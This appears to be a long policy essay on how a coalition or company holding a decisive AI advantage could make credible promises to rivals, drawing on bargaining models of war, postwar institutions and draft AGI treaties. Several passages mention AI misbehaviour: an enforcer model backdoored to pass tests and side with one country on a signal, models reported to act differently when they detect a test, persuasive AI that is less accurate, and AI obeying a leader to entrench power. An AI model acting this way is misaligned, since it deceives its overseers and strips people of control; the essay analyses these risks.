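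Persuasion is harder to detect, because people who have changed their minds answer sincerely. Garbiras-Díaz and colleagues told some Colombians that the former president Álvaro Uribe supported a change to the plan for extra seats. Among people who liked him, this raised support for the change by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. A paragraph of extra information about the plan made little difference. A winner could learn which figures each person admires and obtain or fake their endorsements.

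AI systems can also persuade people directly. In experiments published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Acceptance of a settlement is some evidence that it is legitimate when people can judge the terms for themselves and refuse them. Suppose 80% of people would approve of a fair settlement and 30% of an unfair one. A poll could then help distinguish the two. But if the winner's AI systems could raise approval to 90% in both cases, the poll would no longer help, even if everyone answered sincerely. The winner's leaders could also be misled if they took the high approval as proof that they had governed well.

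## Models of whether a winner's promises can be believed

A winner could offer terms that everyone accepts and later break them. Political scientists have studied such promises mostly to explain why states go to war. Their models also apply to a winner, because they show when a stronger side has reason to keep its word and when a weaker side would rather fight than rely on it.

### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

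*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, if one state would win with probability p, and the losses from fighting would be a for that state and b for its enemy, both prefer any deal that gives that state between p − a and p + b. Such deals exist even when one side is almost certain to win, because the winner also suffers losses from fighting.

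States sometimes fail to reach these deals because each knows more about its own strength than its enemy does and can get better terms by exaggerating it. A state may be unable to prove its real strength, since revealing how it meant to win would help its enemy prepare. A coalition with better AI would have the same difficulty, because the most convincing proof of its lead would be the algorithms its rivals want to copy.

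Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other. He compares it to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk an open gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but neither can rely on the agreement without a sheriff to enforce it. Repeated dealings don't help either, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate. In the model, no peace is stable once striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. A coalition that could disarm its rivals overnight would have an enormous first-strike advantage.

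Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. He thinks growing power is a more common cause. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would press harder and that Austria would have to give way. A declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Many countries might fear a future AI winner for the same reason.

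*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several of these cases. A rising state can try to buy off its rival by giving up a lot now and promising more later. But the rival will not believe a promise that leaves the rising state with less than it could soon take by force. War follows if the amount the rising state could take grows in one step by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. More information doesn't solve this problem. In 1939, Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted and therefore more willing to fight him. Delaney expects commitment problems to be the greater danger in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

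### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A leader and its rival will share a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. The rival can fight now, at a cost of 0.2, with an even chance of winning all ten prizes. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.2, or 4.8. From the second period on, the leader will be too strong for the rival to fight.

The leader can hand over the whole first prize immediately. It can also promise half of the other nine, and may mean it, but nobody could stop it from keeping all nine later. A rival that counts only on the first prize compares 1 with the 4.8 it expects from fighting, so it fights, although an even split of all ten prizes would have given each side 5.

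Now suppose something the leader can't undo guarantees the rival a share g of each later prize. Peace is then worth 1 + 9g to the rival, which is at least 4.8 if g is about 0.42 or more. A rival with less chance of winning would settle for a smaller guarantee.

| Rival's chance of winning a war now | Value of fighting | Guaranteed share of later prizes needed for peace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 42% |
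| 35% | 3.3 | 26% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 12% | 1.0 | None |

The speed of the change also matters. Suppose there is no guarantee, and the leader never gives up more than it must to prevent a war. If the rival's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40% in the second period and stays there, the rival can expect only 3.4 from the later periods. Even with the whole first prize, it would get 4.4, which is less than the 4.8 it expects from fighting at the start, so it fights. But if its chance falls by 5 percentage points each period, from 50% to 5%, the leader can keep the peace by giving it 95% of the first prize, 85% of the second and so on, down to 25% of the eighth and nothing after that. These shares add up to 4.8, as much as the rival expects from fighting. The rival loses much more power in this case, but it loses it slowly enough that the leader has to keep sharing the prizes to prevent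 a war.

A "period" here is however long the two sides need to negotiate a new bargain and put it into effect, so the pace of AI progress matters a great deal. Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that many of its benefits will then take years to become real advantages, because scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make things. If so, the rivals might be able to adjust their bargain as they go. But if a decade brings a century's worth of progress, the balance of power will have changed before diplomats can finish a treaty that takes three years to write. Mazarr also accepts that leaders may act on the belief that a sudden change is coming, even if it isn't.

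Powell also describes a cause of war that does not involve sudden change. A state may decide that removing a threat once is cheaper than paying to deter it forever. AI could reduce both costs, so it is unclear which option a winner would prefer. But a winner that could watch its rivals cheaply would have less reason to destroy their forces.

### Victors who limited their own power

These models explain why promises fail, but some victors have persuaded weaker states to trust them. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) compares the settlements that followed the major wars. Ikenberry describes victory as a windfall of power. The victor can dominate other states, go home and leave them to their disputes, or try to build an order they will support. To build that order, it has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

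Ikenberry argues that leading states increasingly did this by joining institutions that limited what they could do. In 1815 Britain and the other powers that had defeated Napoleon agreed to settle Europe's problems by consulting one another. In 1919 President Wilson proposed the League of Nations. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States helped found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. The order among the industrial democracies after 1945 was the most institutionalised of the three and has been remarkably stable.

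The explanation resembles the case for a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept defeat if the constitution prevents the winners from banning it or cancelling the next vote. Ikenberry says such rules "limit the returns to power". The leading state gives up some immediate gains for an order that should still suit it after its power has declined. Weaker states give up the chance to hold out for better terms later in return for some protection now. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make these bargains more easily because their institutions are harder to abandon.

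The best evidence in Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) is the end of the Cold War. Many realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected the Western alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone. The alliances lasted, and Ikenberry credits binding institutions and American restraint. He also thinks these institutions helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany inside NATO, because they made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

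Realists have other explanations, one of which is that the United States was too strong for anyone to oppose. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of restraint but doubts that institutions bind states. A powerful state may obey a rule for years because the rule suits it, and nobody will find out whether the rule can restrain it until the rule conflicts with its interests. Patrick Porter is harsher and, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 13-7 on The False Promise of Liberal Order*, sees international politics as a ruthless business in which states have to look after themselves.

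One such conflict was the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched without Security Council authorisation and against the wishes of its allies France and Germany. In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) revisits his argument in light of that war, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. These events suggest that institutions can create consequences for a leading state that ignores others, but can't stop a state that is willing to accept them.

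The historical evidence is also limited. The United States never joined the League, so the 1919 settlement provides little evidence about whether binding a leading state works. The settlement of 1815 was among several powers that could resist one another. After 1945, the Soviet threat gave the United States and its allies a strong reason to stay together, and the institutions had decades to become established before that threat disappeared. Schweller and other critics therefore can't rule out that the institutions helped, but Ikenberry can't show how much they did.

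Glaser's (2019) objection matters more for a winner. He argues that the idea of a liberal order concerns relations among its members and neglects the states outside it. American promises to Belgium or Canada did little to reassure the Soviet Union. A coalition with a decisive AI advantage could treat its members fairly and still leave everyone else defenceless.

Ikenberry expects greater inequality after a war to make institutions more attractive to both sides, but this may not hold when the inequality is extreme. The victors he describes limited themselves partly because they expected to grow weaker and partly because ruling by force is expensive. A winner with a lasting lead and an automated army would have neither reason. Its leaders might still worry about who would take control after them. A president who could lose the next election, or a coalition member that distrusted its partners,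 might want firm limits on power they would not always hold.

### What other countries would have reason to believe

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. They argue that this approach deserves to be weighed against other ways of avoiding a war, but don't claim it is the best. The assurances would benefit the United States itself, since a frightened nuclear power might attack before the United States gained the advantage. Such assurances face two difficulties.

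The *power-shift problem* is that penalties that would hurt the United States today might have little effect on it once it had a decisive advantage. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how a government would act if nobody could resist it.

The *type-shift problem* is that leaders and their intentions change. Patell and Guest's model allows for some chance that the winner's government, though restrained now, later turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if it thinks that chance is no greater than what it would lose by fighting now divided by what it would lose if the winner turned on it. If it would lose 10 by fighting and 100 by being subjugated, it will attack when it puts the chance above 10%. Few people would be 90% sure that another country's leaders will still be restrained in twenty years.

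Governments often try to prove their intentions with *costly signals*, which are actions whose drawbacks would supposedly deter an insincere government. Patell and Guest examine four kinds.

| Signal | Example | When the state pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Only if it breaks its word | Embarrassment is small next to the gains from domination |
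| Sunk costs | Spending money now to show good faith | At once, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Keeping up an expensive foreign base | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible costs | A deposit that it gets back by keeping its word | At once, with a refund for restraint | The deposit would have to be enormous |

Spending that a state can't recover, whatever it does later, doesn't separate honest states from dishonest ones here. Both want to avoid an early attack, but the dishonest state wants this more because it hopes to dominate everyone afterwards. It would therefore match anything an honest state spent, wait for its advantage and then break its word. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but in the model it must be at least as large as the gain from domination. For example, the threat of losing a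 deposit of 50 will not restrain a government that expects to gain 100 from breaking its promise.

These results assume that the rival is certain the United States will get a decisive advantage. In reality, the rival would be unsure whether the United States would get one, whether one is possible, and what the Americans would do with it. With those doubts, Patell and Guest think several modest measures together might be enough to prevent an attack. The United States could promote officials with a record of caution, tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, and require Congress to be consulted before a first strike.

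Depending on their wording, such laws could fail to cover an AI-run attack. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm other countries by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready.

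Mazarr wants the United States and China to make formal commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. He agrees that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also wants each side to harden and disperse its systems until a surprise attack could not succeed. This is probably safer than relying on good intentions, but it works by preventing anyone from winning, so it offers no protection if one side gains a decisive advantage anyway.

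### Giving up the ability to break a promise

A winner's promise would be much more believable if the winner had given up the means to break it. Patell and Guest call an action that achieves this a *foreclosure guarantee*. For example, a state might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or systems that can but refuse to.

A state could start by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. Such a rule would be a useful signal if the state had to change it in public, because other countries would notice its removal. It would be a guarantee only if the systems always obeyed it, and developers don't yet know how to ensure that. The winner would also hold the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train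 the rule out.

Other countries would have to check the models they knew about, make sure nobody altered them afterward, and rule out secret ones. They might have to track much of the computing power in the United States. Even a model that refused to design weapons could make discoveries in chemistry or engineering that people then used to build weapons. It could also help build a successor that would not refuse.

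Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to pass the rule on to the next. But an AI that resists changes to its goals is dangerous if those goals contain a mistake, and the same method could preserve a dictator's rules as easily as a treaty's.

Escrow is an alternative that doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. An outsider holds something valuable and keeps it if the owner breaks an agreement. Money is a poor choice, because a patient aggressor could wait for its refund before attacking. AI chips might work better. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy them.

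If the United States left chips in another country as a deposit, it would have to capture them at the same moment as it attacked its victim, which is harder than attacking the victim alone. But the chips would restrain it only if it needed them, and it might be able to build replacements at home. The host would also need the courage to punish a country that could crush it. Nobody has found a convincing way to set the size of the deposit, because one large enough to deter a winner is probably more than any government would agree to hand over.

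Another possibility is defensive weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which the engineer Eric Drexler called "active shields" in 1987. These would reassure other countries only if those countries were sure that nobody could remove the restriction or secretly build weapons without it. The shields would also have to make up most of the arsenal, because a state whose interceptors can shoot down its enemy's retaliatory missiles is freer to attack with any other weapons it has.

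The weapons would also need a reliable way of detecting whether an attack had happened. Their owner might fake an attack on itself, and an enemy might hide a real one. Patell and Guest suggest that simpler limits would be harder to cheat. A missile that disables itself over a particular country only has to track its own location. The United States already puts locks on its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, but these restrain individual officers, not the government that holds the codes.

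A state could also set its own assets to shut down if it attacked first, for example by fitting its military data centres with a switch that cuts their power. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism. Any party could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A physical switch wouldn't depend on other governments' cooperation. But a false alarm could disarm an innocent country, so an enemy would have a strong motive to cause one.

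Patell and Guest admit that escrow, active shields and automatic shutdown are speculative and far outside what governments would consider today. The most credible of these measures also take away most of the winner's advantage. The problem may be fully solved only if the winner can no longer build, hide or use overwhelming weapons, which would end its decisive advantage.

### AI systems as enforcers

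Most of these arrangements need somebody to inspect or punish, and no outsider could do that to a winner. In Walter's study, the guarantors that helped end civil wars had at least as much force as either side. An AI system might serve as the guarantor instead if rivals built it together before any of them had won.

People inside a country can make contracts with strangers because courts and police will enforce them. The American states created an enforcer over themselves when they formed a federal government with its own army. Rival great powers have never done this, partly because whoever commanded a world army could turn it against them.

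An AI enforcer might be easier to trust than a general. Its builders could write its rules in advance, test copies of it in thousands of simulated crises and let every party inspect it. It wouldn't need to seek re-election or provide for a family. It might also examine each side's forces and report only whether they were within the agreed limits, so that rivals could prove their strength without giving away secrets.

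States with an enforcer they trusted could spend less on weapons. Even enemies with completely opposed aims could gain from having one. Powell points out that states would do better to replace a war with a lottery that gave each side the same chance of winning as the war would, but destroyed nothing. States don't do this today because the loser would refuse to give up what it had lost, and an enforcer could make it comply. The main exception would be a state that valued its enemy's suffering for its own sake.

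The idea depends on several conditions:

- AI systems must be able to work out such an agreement and detect violations.
- Governments must allow their systems to negotiate, and must trust the result enough to hand over weapons.
- Each party must be able to check the enforcer well enough, though not perfectly.
- Each party must prefer the agreement to what it expects without one.

Trust may be less of an obstacle than it seems now, because by the time an agreement was possible, leaders would probably already rely on AI systems to run their armies and advise them on strategy. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, since states have signed arms treaties even though some cheating was possible. The agreement only has to be better than a war, or than waiting to find out who wins.

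The enforcer's loyalty is harder to establish. Inspectors can't tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. A saboteur could train it to pass all its tests and then side with one country when it received a certain signal. The inspectors would probably use AI tools to search for such sabotage, and they would have to check those tools too. Some risk of cheating is acceptable when a treaty leaves each country with an army, but much less so when the enforcer controls the only one.

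The enforcer would also need updating, because newer AI systems would eventually be able to outwit it. If people could update it, whoever controlled the updates would control the enforcer. It could design its own successors, but the parties would then have to rely on each version's assessment of the next. Rivals could reduce this risk by sharing control of the weights, though they would still have to judge each proposed change.

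The period before any agreement is possible may also be dangerous. AI that can sabotage a rival or find its submarines might arrive years before AI that rivals trust to keep the peace. During those years, fear of losing everything could lead governments to negotiate, but it could equally lead them to attack while they still had a chance. Nobody has good evidence about which would happen first. The handover would also be risky, because the last country to give up its weapons could attack the others.

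Finally, an enforceable deal is not necessarily a good one, because it would serve whoever held power when the parties made it. Two leaders whose AI systems obeyed them personally could divide the world between them and have the enforcer protect each from his own people. They would never need to fight each other, and their subjects might never be able to remove them.

### Terms agreed before the advantage arrives

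Before anyone has won, a rival can refuse the leader's terms and back up its refusal by threatening war, sabotaging data centres or withholding parts the leader needs. In the worked example, a rival with an even chance of winning could insist on a guaranteed 42% of the later prizes, while one whose chance had fallen to 12% could insist on nothing beyond the first prize. Once one actor has a decisive advantage, the losers have nothing to offer that the winner couldn't take without their agreement.

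Another advantage of early agreement is that governments don't yet know who will win, so each has a selfish reason to support decent terms for losers. If two states each have an even chance of getting everything or nothing, agreeing to an equal split does not lower either state's average result, and it spares both the risk of subjugation. This reason weakens once one side becomes the favourite, so the best time to negotiate is probably before governments feel any urgency to do so.

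However, a winner could break a treaty signed five years before its victory as easily as one signed the day after. The early treaty is safer only if the parties use the intervening years to change who controls what. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI leader could similarly place chips abroad, admit foreign inspectors or give other countries a share of control over its most powerful systems. Other countries could get the leader to do this much more easily while it still needed their cooperation.

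The leader will be tempted to wait, because each month of progress reduces how much it must offer its rivals. But waiting gives them a reason to attack early. Rivals may also hesitate to settle if a small concession now would make it harder to refuse a larger one later. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to demand more. Fearon thinks this fear may have helped to cause a war that both sides wanted to avoid. A country asked to admit inspectors to its data centres could reason the same way, especially if the leader didn't admit them to its own.

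A winner could still limit its own power after victory, either for moral reasons or because its leaders fear their successors. Others should judge an offer to do so mainly by how much control it actually transfers, as with power-sharing after a civil war.

Early bargaining has its own serious flaw, because it rewards the power to do harm. In the model, a rival is guaranteed a share if it might win a war but gets nothing if it certainly couldn't. Most countries have no realistic chance of defeating a leading AI power, or even of delaying it. A bargain between the United States and China could therefore keep the peace between them while leaving out most of the world's people. For the bargain to pass the procedural test of legitimacy, the negotiations would have to include countries that can't force their way in.

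## Proposals for governing after a decisive AI advantage

Very few people have written down terms that a leading AI power and everyone else could agree on before anyone gains a decisive advantage. The most detailed terms come from Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes that the group calls work in progress and mostly doesn't plan to continue. The series proposes that a coalition of democracies build AGI under a temporary treaty. Other researchers want governments to prevent superintelligence, at least for now. One reason to agree with them is that perhaps no terms could make a winner's rule legitimate.

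### How a research project could become a government

In the Forethought note behind the opening case, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue that an AGI project with a decisive advantage could become a world government without anyone deciding that it should. The rules for running its board would then in effect be the rules for running the world, so they think anyone setting up an AGI project should ask what kind of government it would make. They hold their own answers weakly and consider only this possibility, not everything else that matters in building AGI.

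They would start with governments, because company boards weren't designed to hold political power and are untested at it. They expect that if a company got close to AGI, its government would step in anyway, in a hurry and without foreign partners. They want several governments involved so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

MacAskill and Hadshar would also limit control to democracies. The United States would probably refuse to hand power to a global assembly, and pressing it to do so might make it go ahead alone. They also think a global assembly would add little. Extending a say from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion multiplies the number represented by only ten or so, compared with a hundred million when moving from one ruler to a hundred million people. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people said rule by a strong leader or the military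 would be a good way to govern their country, against 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

The arithmetic may be a fair guide to how many different moral views a government would hear, but it is a poor justification to offer the people left out, because that last factor of ten determines whether they have a vote. The survey also does little to justify excluding them, since someone who would accept a strong leader at home may still object to being ruled by foreigners.

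Within the coalition, each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If every country had an equal vote, about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. Tying votes to population would reward whoever could create new citizens fastest. But MacAskill and Hadshar accept that fixed shares could eventually bear little relation to where people live.

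### The draft treaty

MacAskill turned these principles into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He is sure many of the details are wrong, but thinks a concrete draft is easier to criticise and improve. He modelled it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

The treaty would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he assumes the United States would refuse.

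Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can slow down at dangerous moments. The treaty is therefore meant to create a very large lead and to make that lead safe by dividing control of it.

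| Who receives equity | Share | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Anyone who buys the rest, including companies | 23% | Only if a country owns it |

Countries would be in good standing if they had not attacked a member or trained very large models without the project's permission. They could buy access to some of the project's AI and trade in products made with it. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

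The United States might accept this because it would keep most of the control, share the cost and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also make threats, such as the Netherlands withholding the machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a group first and bargain together. He concedes that many of their threats sound unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed they were about to lose all their power.

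### An ordinary vote and a major one

The project would make most decisions by a simple majority of votes, with exceptions listed in Forethought's draft. The list doesn't include changes to the size of training run for which members need the project's permission, initially 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. With 52% of the votes, the United States could raise this limit even if every other shareholder objected, and could block a change that all the others wanted.

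Major decisions include deploying a new model, deciding whose interests the AI must serve, judging whether a country is in good standing, and amending the treaty. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). If the United States and five other founders want to deploy a model, and the eight smaller founders hold equal parts of their 15%, the six meet the founder requirement but have only 61.4% of the votes. They need another 5.3 percentage points from other countries. All nine founders together have 67%, just enough to pass a decision on their own.

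This balance is close to Intelsat's. Under Intelsat's first agreements, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and needed another 12.5 percentage points for important decisions, or about 31% of the votes it didn't hold. Under the draft treaty, it would need another 14.7 points, which is about the same share of the votes it wouldn't hold.

Companies can buy equity but can't vote. If only shares held by shareholders who can vote are counted, every share a company buys raises the American percentage of the vote.

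| Who owns the 23% | US share of the votes | Further equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries own all of it | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Companies own 12 points of it | 59.1% | 6.7 points |
| Companies own all of it | 67.5% | None |

In the last case, the United States could reach two-thirds of the vote alone. If the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes either, it could do so once companies owned 12% of the equity. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so the United States would have two-thirds on the first day if unsold equity doesn't vote.

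Only the founders' rule would then prevent one country from making every major decision. MacAskill includes that rule in his summary but leaves it out of the draft treaty text, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could decide alone which countries were in good standing, rewrite the AI's instructions and postpone the treaty's expiry. This is surely an oversight, since he wants real limits on American power. It could easily be corrected by fixing each country's votes, no matter who buys the remaining equity, and adding the founders' rule to the treaty.

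### Split weights, kill switches and promises to outsiders

Forethought's proposal also divides the means of running the AI among the founding countries, so that the United States can't ignore their votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founders a part. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

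These measures come closer than any voting rule to the shared control that made power-sharing work after civil wars. MacAskill designed them for the moment when AGI exists and the American government considers taking over the data centres on its own soil. But the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that seized a working data centre might get a usable copy. It might also disconnect the switch before anyone abroad could press it. If a single founder can shut everything down, New Zealand's prime minister could halt the world's most important machines, and other governments would have a strong reason to pressure him or her.

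Countries outside the project would get only promises that it would not use AI to violate their sovereignty and that it would give them a fair share of resources that technology makes newly valuable. These promises would cover only countries in good standing. A state that trained its own large model would lose the sovereignty promise as well as trade with the project, though it would have the most reason to fear the project. Members could at least extend the sovereignty promise to every country and penalize such states only by cutting off trade. A separate rule could cover training runs dangerous enough to justify force.

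The draft is explicitly an interim arrangement. The members must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Five years is short for a constitution, but if AI progress were very fast, the project could become impossible to resist well before talks on the definitive arrangements began.

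### When the winner is a company

MacAskill and Hadshar's doubts about companies are easier to assess now that Anthropic, a leading AI developer and the maker of the Claude models, has published the rules for who controls it. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Those shares gave their buyers very little power, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains who has the rest.

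| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through a single share | 50.1% of the votes on almost everything, including the directors the trust doesn't choose |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through another single share | The election of a majority of the board |
| Public shareholders | The other 49.9% of the votes, however many shares they own |

If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are cast in proportion to the public's. The share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date. Its trustees, who may not hold a financial stake in the company, include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the trustees fill their own vacancies, and a board committee can put one of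 their choices for director to an employee vote.

These rules settle who can appoint and dismiss the directors. Anthropic's legal form also protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, which is an advantage over an ordinary company. Gadinis (2026) explains in *Berkeley Law professor* that the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' money against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

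The rules settle much less about how the company would use overwhelming power. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asked who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said he had seen nothing that explicitly required the company to leave this to the board. Rules about electing directors also don't determine whose orders the AI would follow if the board and the chief executive disagreed, and they give people outside the company no say.

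Formal authority can also fail when people resist it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. OpenAI has since agreed with California's attorney general that a safety committee in its controlling non-profit can halt the release of a model. An executive with a decisive advantage would be harder to remove than Altman was. AI systems that obeyed him could do the employees' work, so he wouldn't need the support of employees or investors.

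The board would also have to know what was happening inside the company. Gadinis points out that insiders knew about the major corporate frauds of the past fifty years well before outsiders did, and thinks monitoring is where Anthropic most needs to improve. The company warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of the company's code.

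All these arrangements depend on a state with power over the company. A trust can elect directors because a court will recognise its share and the police will enforce the court's order. If the company could overrule the state, the trust would have only the rights that the people in control of the AI chose to respect. A charter can therefore reduce the chance that the company becomes a dictatorship, but it can't make the company a legitimate government.

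### Lock-in and the value of changing one's mind

People who negotiate peace usually want their terms to last, because the alternative is often another war. Bad terms tend to collapse or give way to better ones in time. Germany's 1921 reparations schedule, for example, lasted little more than a year in its original form.

Human institutions change because rulers die, successors reinterpret their instructions, and rebels or foreign armies seize power. AI could remove these chances to correct a bad settlement, as Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). An institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its goals in many places and repair any errors in them. It could also restart an early version of one of its systems to check whether later ones had drifted. If it controlled all the police and soldiers, its subjects couldn't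 remove it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided that AI systems can be made to follow chosen goals reliably and no outside power interferes.

Those are large assumptions. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays helped popularise the idea, had earlier listed it among the weakest parts of his own argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". But the worry doesn't depend on an arrangement lasting millions of years. If nobody could change it for two centuries, several generations would live under a mistake that their ancestors had made in a hurry.

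So a settlement should create a lasting peace while leaving its terms open to change. El Salvador has managed both since 1992, and its former guerrillas have won and lost elections.

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill defines *viatopia* as an intermediate state in which society keeps its options open and is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks a final goal, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to choose between them when they all arrive together. People who want different futures can still agree on things that would help them reach any of those futures, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose well, including debates in which better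 arguments tend to win.

For a winner, this would mean postponing actions it can't undo. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives the example of claims in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that collected a small part of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them, and its temporary lead would become permanent. MacAskill suggests restricting such claims for now and writing an expiry date into every major new law. A law could expire after a set number of years, or after a set amount of computation so that the limit keeps pace with AI systems that think much faster than people.

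Viatopia is a useful aim but a weak test of legitimacy. By MacAskill's more precise definition, a society qualifies if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose the best outcome is worth 100, and a society has a 60% chance of reaching a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing. Its expected value is 54, so it qualifies. Rule by a single winner could also qualify if the winner seemed likely enough to govern wisely. MacAskill allows that some people will refuse to call any future good if a dictator imposed it, but his definition leaves that judgment to them.

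MacAskill's proposal also leaves open who does the steering. One reader of the essay complained that its "we" is ambiguous, because most people are unwilling or unable to hold the discussion it imagines. A winner might accept this and decide to hold the discussion alone. One of MacAskill's conditions is that a viatopia's institutions should be hard for anyone to overturn. Like the principles that Germany's Basic Law puts beyond amendment, this modest form of lock-in is acceptable only if it protects people's ability to change the rest.

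### Two interim arrangements

Intelsat is MacAskill's main precedent. In 1964 the United States had the technology to build a satellite network alone, but chose to build one with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the first agreements as very favourable to the Americans, whose share of the vote could never fall below 50.5%. The other members accepted this partly because the agreements required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. Negotiations began in 1969, and the permanent terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40% and took management of the network away from an American company.

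The United States kept its word to countries much weaker in this technology, which is encouraging. But it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it could hardly do that by imposing a system on them. It also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them. And it was giving up only some influence over telephone calls and television, which mattered far less than the ability to disarm the Soviet Union would have. When the Cold War ended and the satellites faced competition from cables, American support faded, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

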